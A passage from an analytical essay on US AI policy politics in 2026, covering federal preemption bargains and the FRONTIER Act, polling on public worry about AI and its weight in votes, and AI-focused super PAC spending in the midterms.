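While Republicans were looking for a way to revive the moratorium, some of their opponents were discussing a "grand bargain" that would give safety advocates federal rules for frontier models and give accelerationists broad preemption of the state laws they oppose. In October 2025, researchers, company staff and policy advisers from several camps met in Berkeley for The Curve, a three-day conference. Leicht reports in *A Coalition For The Future* that the bargain dominated many of the private conversations there.

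Leicht thought the deal was good in itself and that few people he met there would have refused it. He expected AI politics to become uglier in 2026, as politicians found the issues that worked best in short clips. He thought that if the two sides spent the year fighting each other, people who did not share their optimism about AI would write the rules. He advised thinking twice before using a super PAC against someone "almost as optimistic about technology as yourself".

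Safety advocates had a lot to gain from a federal law. State laws made companies publish safety plans, but no state could build a national system of evaluators or easily stop a model that was spreading across the country. A federal law could also cover a company that moved its offices out of California. Accelerationists would get a single rulebook and protection from whichever state wanted the strictest rules, at a time when a Republican president could appoint the officials in charge.

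That last advantage was one of the safety advocates' main worries. An administration that disliked the federal rules could appoint lenient officials or withhold funding for enforcement, and the states would still be powerless to step in. Accelerationists feared that a small regulator would grow. Once Congress had accepted that frontier models needed federal supervision, a later Congress could add licensing without offering anything in return.

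Broad preemption could have removed protections for people who were not part of the bargain, such as musicians protected from voice cloning or job applicants protected from biased software, in return for rules about bioweapons. Safety advocates who accepted the bargain would have given up laws that their allies in July had fought to save. A narrower bargain, giving up only state laws on catastrophic risk, would be fairer to those allies, but accelerationists would get much less from it.

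Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Two software and technology trade groups supported it, but Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO were among the critics of its preemption clause, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had led the House's AI task force with Obernolte, joined his fellow co-chairs of a House AI commission in saying the draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed it.

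The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would override state rules only on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets of the override.

Even this clause applies more widely than the federal duties that would replace the state laws. Those duties apply only to companies that have trained a model above the act's computing threshold, but *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, restricts state rules for anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A company whose models all fell below the threshold would have no federal duties under the act, and California could not lower its own threshold to cover that company. For such developers, the ceiling would work like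 the old moratorium, at least on catastrophic risk. The clause also bars only "new" obligations, so lawyers could argue about whether it affects laws already in force.

### Why promises are hard to enforce

Leicht's essay is mostly about distrust. Many people at The Curve had taken opposite sides on SB 1047, and both camps were raising money for super PACs. Within weeks, the public call to prohibit superintelligence confirmed many observers' fears about the safety movement, while attacks on Anthropic over SB 53 made others doubt that accelerationists wanted a compromise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, published a conciliatory post about his disagreements with safety advocates, and many of them replied in a similar tone. But Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy arm of the accelerationists' main super PAC, said his group supported preemption even without new federal consumer protections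 for AI, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*.

The table below models the deal as a game, using invented numbers where higher is better. Each cell gives the safety advocates' result first and the accelerationists' second. Safety advocates break the deal by securing the federal rules and then getting states to regulate frontier models under another name. Accelerationists break it by securing preemption and then depriving the federal regulator of resources.

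| Illustration | Accelerationists keep the deal | Accelerationists break it |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety advocates keep the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Safety advocates break it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Safety advocates and accelerationists would each get 3 points if both kept the deal and only 1 if both broke it. But each side gets one point more by breaking the deal, whatever the other does. If both expect this, they end up with 1 each or never sign, even if neither side is malicious.

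Dealing with each other repeatedly can help both sides keep their word. Suppose a side that breaks its word gets 4 points once and then 1 in every later round, because the other side never trusts it again, while a side that keeps its word gets 3 each time. With these numbers, a side does better by keeping its word if the chance of another round is always above one in three. This supports holding conferences like The Curve, where the same people keep meeting, but it applies less well to Congress, where an election can replace the people who made the promise.

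The promises are also unequal. A company can use preemption as a defence in court as soon as the law takes effect. Federal oversight depends on officials to write regulations, license evaluators and punish companies, and a president can slow all of this down. Safety advocates would therefore take the larger risk unless the law itself reduced what accelerationists could gain by cheating.

Congress could do this by delaying preemption until licensed evaluators had started work. An expiry date would also help, because accelerationists would need a working federal system to persuade Congress to renew preemption. The June draft had an expiry date, but Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and the July bill's preemption clause has none.

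The July bill does give states some power to enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could receive companies' audit and evaluation reports and sue for up to $1 million per violation per day, so safety advocates would not have to depend entirely on Washington. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait until the federal one ended, so an unfriendly administration could delay a strong state case by filing a weak one.

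### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress and a majority of governorships in November 2026. That weakened the case for the bargain discussed at The Curve, because safety advocates had less to fear from having no deal. In the illustration, their result without a deal was 1. If friendlier state governments and a friendlier Congress raised it to 3, advocates would have no reason to give up state laws, even in a deal with people they trusted completely.

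Within weeks, on 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps to build better AI, and that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. Accelerationists who refused to bargain in 2025 might then have got broad preemption in exchange for modest federal rules. They now faced a proposal with stricter rules and hardly any preemption.

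But Democrats cannot pass this version alone. They will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives in January. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to help. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, which would require the votes of about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued in June that Republicans could not override state laws without Democratic votes, and since November Democrats have had much the same problem with federal safety rules.

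A stalemate leaves state laws in force, which suits people who mainly want to protect children or limit hiring software. It is worse for safety advocates who expect dangerous models within a year or two, because the states' frontier laws still rely mostly on disclosure. These advocates have a reason to offer Republicans something less than broad preemption. For example, Congress could let a company satisfy every state's paperwork with one federal report, while leaving states free to demand higher standards. That would reduce companies' compliance costs without asking safety advocates to rely on an unfriendly regulator.

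The Republicans to negotiate with include Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. The caucus already has more than two dozen members from both parties. But at a debate on preemption with Schruers and Fiefia in Washington on 1 December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said he did not expect a bill to become law within a year. Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive bill could pass in that time, and he plans to bring his own bill back in Utah.

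## What voters think about AI and how much it moves their votes

Whether any of these bills passes depends partly on what legislators think voters will reward. Polls show that most Americans worry about AI, but a worried person may not support a particular rule, and someone who supports the rule may still choose a candidate for other reasons. Campaigners often quote figures for worry as if they measured salience, which is the weight an issue has in a voter's choice of candidate.

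### How the question changes the answer

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. The share of respondents who said AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | Question | Too fast, slow down or stop | Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
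| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% | Not published |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% | 82% / 59% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right? | 64% | 76% / 54% |
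| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace? | 59% | 64% / 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep or speed up the current pace of AI research and development? | 55% | 68% / 41% |

CBS and Quinnipiac interviewed people about a week apart, yet their results differ by 22 points. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac gave respondents a reason to stop or slow down, which was to allow time for safety evaluations, but no reason to carry on. CBS gave no reasons for either. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop altogether, compared with 12% in CBS's, so halt advocates and accelerationists can each cite the poll that better supports their position.

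Poll results also depend on how pollsters treat undecided people. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents held that view in February, compared with 71% in the Economist/YouGov poll. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures are 75% for Pew and 76% for the Economist/YouGov poll.

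### Party, age and income

The gap between the parties seems to have widened during 2026. In early June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By October the gap had grown from 5 points to 23. The later poll covered only registered voters, so the two are not strictly comparable, but between the two polls Trump called the danger from AI a hoax and Democrats began to campaign against him on the issue.

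Political scientists disagree about how voters and parties come to hold the same views. *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* (Saunders 2026) contrasts two theories. In the first, party leaders take sides and their voters follow. In the second, which Saunders helped to develop, voters already have fairly consistent beliefs and move to whichever party comes to share them. If the first theory is right, Trump can talk Republicans out of worrying about AI, whereas if the second is right, Republicans who distrust Silicon Valley will go on distrusting it.

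So far there is some evidence for both. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll of 2,545 adults that ABC conducted with the Washington Post and Ipsos on 9–13 October. Among Republicans who identify with MAGA, 80% approved of Trump's handling of AI, but other Republicans split almost evenly. 54% of all Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 80% of Democrats. The Republican majority matters more to the safeguards coalition, which needs Republican votes in the Senate.

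Young adults are now among the groups most hostile to AI. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. But in January, people over 65 were more worried about the pace than younger people, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, and in June YouGov found people under 45 more content with it than older people. Young people may have changed their minds over the summer, but the pollsters asked different questions, so comparing their results is a poor way to identify a trend. Young people were already pessimistic about work in March, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number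 of jobs, with Generation Z the most pessimistic.

Income makes less difference than age or party. In the ABC poll, majorities at every income level saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and similar majorities saw a high risk of greater inequality.

### Which dangers people fear

ABC's pollsters also asked how great a risk people saw of several particular harms.

| Possible result of AI's growth | Share who see a "high risk" |
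|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |

A third of the country fears extinction from AI. That is a remarkable number, but extinction is still the least common fear in the table, and only 24% of Republicans share it. The list has no item on children, so it can't show whether parents worry more about chatbots than about jobs.

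The top row is somewhat encouraging for the coalition, since large cyberattacks are one of the catastrophes its bills cover. Many people who fear hacking are probably thinking of their bank accounts rather than the power grid, but a law that makes companies test for hacking ability would address both. Two-thirds of people do not rate the danger of extinction as high, which is a drawback for a campaign that opens with it.

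The same person can have more than one of these fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up the film *Terminator*. He also said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

The reasons people give for their views on data centres depend heavily on whether the pollster supplies a list. In March, 65% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their view of data centres in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data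 Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that only 10% named utility costs, while 28% named the environment, 15% their quality of life and 13% a broad distrust of AI and its industry. People may readily accept electricity bills as a reason but not think of them unprompted. Some of the answers about the environment may also have been partly about energy.

### From worry to support for a rule

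About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans gave both aims similar weight. Fewer than half gave the same priority to competing with China, so that argument, the accelerationists' most effective in Washington, has less force with the public.

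But agreeing that humans should control AI doesn't settle what a law should require. Amodei, Bannon and Sanders could all endorse human control and still disagree about every clause of the FRONTIER Act. Support does hold up when questions are somewhat more specific. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned that autumn, found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for a ban, and few respondents had probably thought about who would prove that the AI was safe.

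A higher electricity bill is more concrete to voters than slower AI development. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, a Politico poll found that 37% of people would support a data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would raise their energy bill by $5 a month and to 12% at $50. Support for testing AI might fall in the same way if the question mentioned a more expensive chatbot or a delayed medicine.

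Many voters also want the government to write rules for AI but don't trust it to do so. In the January Fox poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In October, 49% told ABC they trusted neither party to handle it.

### Expecting extinction and voting on groceries

The clearest evidence on how highly voters prioritize AI comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but just 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

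That leaves about 2% of voters who expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, about one in 18 put AI in their top two priorities. Both ratios are rough because of rounding, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had hardly any effect on what people wanted from politicians.

Some of them may not have meant it, since people can agree with an alarming statement in a survey without ever having acted on it. Others may feel, like Theusch, that there is nothing they can do. Others may not feel harmed yet. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

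Senior congressional staff did not expect AI to decide many votes either. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey, asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Of those surveyed, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI and data centres.

### What the exit polls can and cannot tell

In an NBC poll in October, only 3% said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. But in NBC's exit poll on election day, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

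These results are compatible because the October poll made people choose one issue, while the exit poll let voters call data centres crucial without ranking them against other issues. The exit poll also asked voters to pick a single top issue, but AI was not among the six options, so we can't tell how many would have chosen it. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) reports that 39% chose the economy, 33% the state of democracy, 14% immigration, and the rest health, foreign policy or crime.

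The survey item also doesn't separate views on AI from views on data centres. News reports variously say it was about data centres, AI data centres, or AI and data centres. Suppose three voters answered "crucial", one because of a high electricity bill, one because they lost a job as a translator, and one because reading Yudkowsky made them fear an AI catastrophe. Moving the data centre to the next county would satisfy the first voter but make no difference to the third. If all 56% were like the first voter, the result would be no evidence of demand for safety laws. People who support data centres, such as an electrician who wants the building work, could also have answered "crucial".

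A better poll would ask about AI and data centres separately, or put one question to a random half of the sample and the other to the rest. Even then, views on the two would overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. Opposition to a data centre also didn't always decide a person's vote. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new one in their area, and most of them still voted Republican.

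There is some evidence that the issue helped Democrats. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres preferred the local Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. The researchers still found a link after accounting for party, ideology and demographics, so it can't be explained simply by Democrats disliking data centres and voting for Democrats. But a voter who had turned against Trump over prices might have turned against his data centres at the same time.

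Dave Vorland, who works for a group backed by technology companies, published contrary figures in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) replies that by November so many Republicans had also turned against data centres that the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new message, which would make it look less effective than it was.

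### Testing the message and the messenger

Experiments can measure a message's effect better than exit polls can, because researchers randomly assign who sees it. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments showed that stories about extinction can raise worry about catastrophe. Raising demand for policy may be harder. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave some of their 2,440 American respondents one of three texts, in which experts expected human-level AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The earlier dates did not noticeably increase support for retraining or a basic income. That is discouraging for campaigners who rely on short timelines, although respondents in 2024 had seen much weaker AI than today's, and the policies were about jobs rather than testing AI.

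Who backs a policy can affect voters' opinions of it as much as what the policy says. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, on the same Politico poll, reports that opinions of data centres "swing noticeably" when people associate them with Trump. Safety rules could lose support in the same way if Republicans come to associate them with Democrats, or if Democrats come to associate them with Anthropic. Guardrails Action found that three-quarters of voters would think less of a candidate with AI money, which is some evidence of the second risk, but people who say an endorsement would put them off often vote for the candidate anyway. An experiment could measure the effect by describing the same AI testing bill to several random groups and changing only the sponsor.

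### Whether broad but shallow support can pass a law

Suppose that in a state with a million voters, 700,000 want companies to test dangerous models, and 2% of those care enough to change their vote. A senator who blocks a law requiring the tests loses 14,000 votes. If they all go to the senator's opponent, the margin moves by 2.8 percentage points, which matters only in a close race. The gratitude of an industry with a very large advertising budget could help offset that loss. NDTV Profit points out that a determined opponent of a bill also has the easier task, since they only need to stop it at one stage.

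Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thinks the elections changed this calculation and expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. He may be right about data centres, where voters have punished politicians, but members seem less certain to fear losing their seats over the licensing of evaluators.

Salience can also change much faster than opinion. Reason describes data centres as "a practical non-issue as early as last year". Opposition to having one nearby was already 65% in Quinnipiac's March poll and only 72% in ABC's October poll, but in those months the subject moved from zoning meetings to Senate campaigns, and people started to hear about it from candidates.

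Many in the coalition expect a serious AI incident to do the same for safety rules. The Hugging Face break-in in July offers little support for this, though nobody was hurt in it. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, and after the summer's break-ins and resignations the figure among registered voters was also 71%. By contrast, after the September 2001 attacks, the share of Americans who told Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem rose from under 1% to 46% within a month, and Congress passed the Patriot Act by the end of October.

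That sort of attention doesn't last. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public alarm about a problem tends to fade once people see what solving it would require. Legislators may therefore have only weeks to act, and they will use whatever bill is already drafted. That could be the FRONTIER Act, but a frightened public might find a ban on data centres easier to understand.

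## Campaign money in the 2026 US elections

Money can help candidates who favour or oppose AI rules even if voters hardly care about AI, because the advertisements don't have to mention it. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026) puts all outside spending on congressional races at $3.69 billion, so the AI groups' share was about 2%. But they put most of their money into primaries, where few people vote, and in some races they outspent the candidates they backed, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in June.

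### From donor to advertisement

A candidate's own campaign may take only a few thousand dollars from each donor. Super PACs have had no such limit since 2010, when the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United*. They must name their donors and report their independent expenditures, meaning money they spend for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign.

Donors can stay anonymous by giving to a nonprofit that funds a super PAC. For example, a donor can give to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, which can pass the money to Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC that supports Democrats. If the super PAC spends the money on a television advertisement, it reports the advertisement and the nonprofit's gift, but the public never learns who the donor was. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Jobs and Democracy received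 nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in the second quarter of 2026.

Both large AI networks have separate super PACs for each party. Public First Action also funds Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Its rival, Leading the Future, sent $10 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Separate PACs can help Republicans in primaries avoid having to explain why a group running television ads for them is also trying to elect Democrats.

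The advertisements mostly avoid AI. One supporting Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, quoted Trump's promise that she "will never let you down". Another praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies. Avoiding AI makes sense if the aim is to win, since *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. It also makes a victory weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy. Many people who watched the Maloy advertisement do not know who paid for it, although Maloy does.

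### The crypto industry's example

Leading the Future borrowed its plan from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be Fairshake's spokesman. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and distrusted crypto. Fairshake took credit for his loss, saying that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

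The main purpose of such a campaign is to frighten other politicians. Suppose a super PAC has $100 million and threatens to spend $10 million against anyone who sponsors a certain bill. If only three members of Congress are interested, each can expect the full $10 million attack, and if all three drop the bill, the super PAC wins without spending anything. If 50 members sponsor it, the super PAC can spend only $2 million against each. The threat works best against the first sponsors, and it fails if enough members ignore it or if somebody promises to defend the sponsors.

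In *Failing the Future* (April 2026), Leicht doubted that Leading the Future could repeat Fairshake's success. Politicians fear such a network only if everyone attributes its opponents' defeats to its money, and Leicht thought it had picked a poor first target in Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Bores was likeable and his law was moderate, so the attacks brought him publicity and donations. Other moderates might conclude that fighting the accelerationists would bring them the same.

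Fairshake has since become somewhat less intimidating. Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026 and won, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

### Three networks

| Network | Main donors | Main vehicles | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman: $25 million from each man and from the couple | Think Big; American Mission; Building the Future; a nonprofit, Build American AI | Support likely winners in both parties and attack a prominent advocate of regulation |
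| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million; Amodei, $1 million; AI researchers; anonymous donors | Public First Action (nonprofit); Jobs and Democracy; Defending Our Values; Public First PAC | Support candidates who favour AI rules, often in close races |
| Populist groups | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Guardrails Alliance; Tomorrow Together | Defeat candidates whom they link to the AI industry |

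Leading the Future started in August 2025 and later announced that donors had committed $140 million, but some of this money never arrived. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its main committee had reported receiving only $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS (2026). Brockman then backed out of a second gift of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway, the only Democrat among its named donors, said he would not give again. Hashim and Irwin found that the main committee received no new donations between July and September. It finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

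Leading the Future's largest donors also influence politics in other ways. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Less than half of that went to Leading the Future, so its results are a poor measure of what their money achieved in Washington.

Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million before Anthropic made its second gift of $20 million, so Anthropic has supplied at most about two-fifths of the money. The safety side's other donors include Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund. He said in *AI safety money floods into political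 races* (Curi, 2026) that he started giving because he did not want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money had shaped what candidates were willing to say.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million but did not allow it to spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026). This condition matters less than it appears to, because Anthropic's money can free other donations for elections. Suppose the nonprofit needs $10 million for staff, polling and lobbying, and other donors have given it $10 million. If Anthropic's money covers those expenses, the other $10 million can all go to super PACs. Tax law also bars such nonprofits from making elections their primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean more than half of their spending. Each dollar of Anthropic's money spent on other work therefore lets the nonprofit spend nearly one more dollar on elections.

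The populist groups are smaller. Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and nonprofit by mid-October, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending that month. Some Democrats complained that opposing members of their party could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

Meta has focused on state politics. In 2025 it set up the American Technology Excellence Project, which supports state candidates in both parties, and a separate committee for California, and by early 2026 it had committed $65 million to state elections. Since states pass most of America's AI laws, spending on these races may be a better investment than spending on Congress. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that by August, super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate were also putting money into state races.

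### Why the totals disagree

News reports after the election gave very different figures for the same campaigns.

| Who spent it | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Over $63 million | The group's own total for the midterms |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | The network's spending, as reported by NDTV Profit |
| All groups favouring safeguards | $44.4 million | Federal independent expenditures that Transformer had counted by 6 November |
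| The industry side | $27.9 million | The same |

The first two figures are much larger because independent expenditures are only one kind of political spending. A network also pays staff, commissions polls and runs issue advertisements, which contain no call to vote for a candidate. Public First gave $3 million to another super PAC that supported Scott Wiener for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida, which federal filings on congressional races do not include. Transformer's figure for the safeguards side also includes the populist groups and other allies, so Public First's own share of the $44.4 million must be smaller still.

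Transformer's figure for the industry is probably too low, even for federal advertising. Hashim and Irwin had already put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives $27.4 million for the primaries alone, and Stan adds about $10 million for the general election. Some of the difference comes from spending for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Gage notes was $3.2 million in federal records but $4.8 million in press reports.

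If the industry side spent about $37 million on federal races and the safeguards side $44 million, their total of about $81 million is close to the $79 million in White's tracker. I would use these figures to compare advertising, and the groups' own totals to roughly gauge their whole effort. By either measure, the groups that wanted more regulation outspent those that wanted less, which few people expected when Leading the Future began.

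Committees had until 3 December to file reports on the last weeks of the campaign, so the totals may still rise. The early reports mostly show that the AI networks spent far less than the largest individual donor, Elon Musk. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) says his total had grown by $41 million, to six times what all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $2.5 million to Trump's super PAC.

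### New York's 12th district

The two large networks opposed each other directly in only one race, the Democratic primary for the safe Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. The candidates included Bores and Micah Lasher, both state legislators, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy.

Leading the Future, an accelerationist group, spent about $8 million against Bores. Its advertisements attacked him for support he received in 2022 from Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive later convicted of fraud. One evidently appealed to concern about AI safety, with the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

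On the other side, Public First's network spent $13.2 million to support Bores according to HR NEWS, or about $15 million according to NDTV Profit. Rogelberg gives a total of $19 million for all the groups that favoured AI safety. One of these was Dream NYC, whose largest donors were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee, so OpenAI's staff and leaders were funding opposite sides of the race. On Rogelberg's figures, Bores's supporters outspent the industry by about 2.4 to 1.

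Bores lost on 23 June, with 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%. His supporters outspent the groups opposing him, but a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million to support Lasher. Together, the money against Bores and the money for Lasher came to about $18 million, nearly as much as Bores's supporters had. Lasher also had endorsements from Nadler, Bloomberg and Governor Hochul.

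The polls also don't show what effect the AI money had. In March, Public First's poll showed Bores in first place with 20%, while Leading the Future's showed him at 11%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. By election day he had gained 15 or 24 points, depending on the poll. But Lasher, who had 19% in one poll and 6% in the other, gained at least 20. Prediction markets already had Lasher far ahead in March. The attacks may have lost Bores the election, or the counter-spending may have made a hopeless race close. The two sides' $27 million of advertising may also have mostly cancelled out.

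Leading the Future kept Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, out of Congress, but it did not get a friendlier member in his place. Lasher, who won the race, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores said the attacks had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

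The network might still have succeeded if it frightened other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them. Leading the Future's message was that anyone who regulates AI without the industry's agreement will become a target, while Public First's was that they will have help. A legislator who watched this race could have learned both lessons, and also that $19 million of help may not be enough.

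There is little sign that the warning worked. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after the primary, and more than two dozen members have joined the new House caucus on AI safety. But any legislators it did deter would be much harder to identify, because they would have taken no action.

### The retreat from the general election

Both networks spent far less after June. Sledge found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general-election races. He attributes the drop to the industry learning how unpopular AI had become.

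Unpopularity probably explains some of it, but Public First, which was on the more popular side, had spent only $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October, compared with Leading the Future's $7.4 million. Money also has more effect in primaries. Most congressional seats are safe for one party, so the primary effectively chooses the member, and a few thousand votes can decide it. Leading the Future said its money did more in primaries to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI.

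Aaron Flint won his Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after American Mission spent $877,000 on advertisements for him. The group spent another $590,000 on him in the general election, which he lost.

### What the November results show

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First supported won in 2026 (59%). Of the 48 whom Leading the Future supported, 41 had won (85%) when NDTV Profit published the count, with two races still undecided. These rates are hard to compare because the two networks chose their candidates very differently.

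Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reported this in March. In Texas, American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, two Republicans endorsed by Trump. Both won primaries that were never close. Public First's three Texas candidates all went to run-offs.

A super PAC can achieve a high win rate without influencing any race. If it supports 40 candidates who are certain to win and eight with even chances, it should expect 44 wins out of 48 even if its advertisements have no effect. Fairshake's record shows a similar pattern. Fairshake told a newsletter that 86 of its 93 candidates had won. White found that the group won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

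By contrast, only two of the 40 candidates Musk substantially supported won. The difference in win rates doesn't show that Leading the Future's money was 17 times as effective as his, because Musk spent most of his money on Republicans in hard races, in a year when Democrats gained at least 45 House seats.

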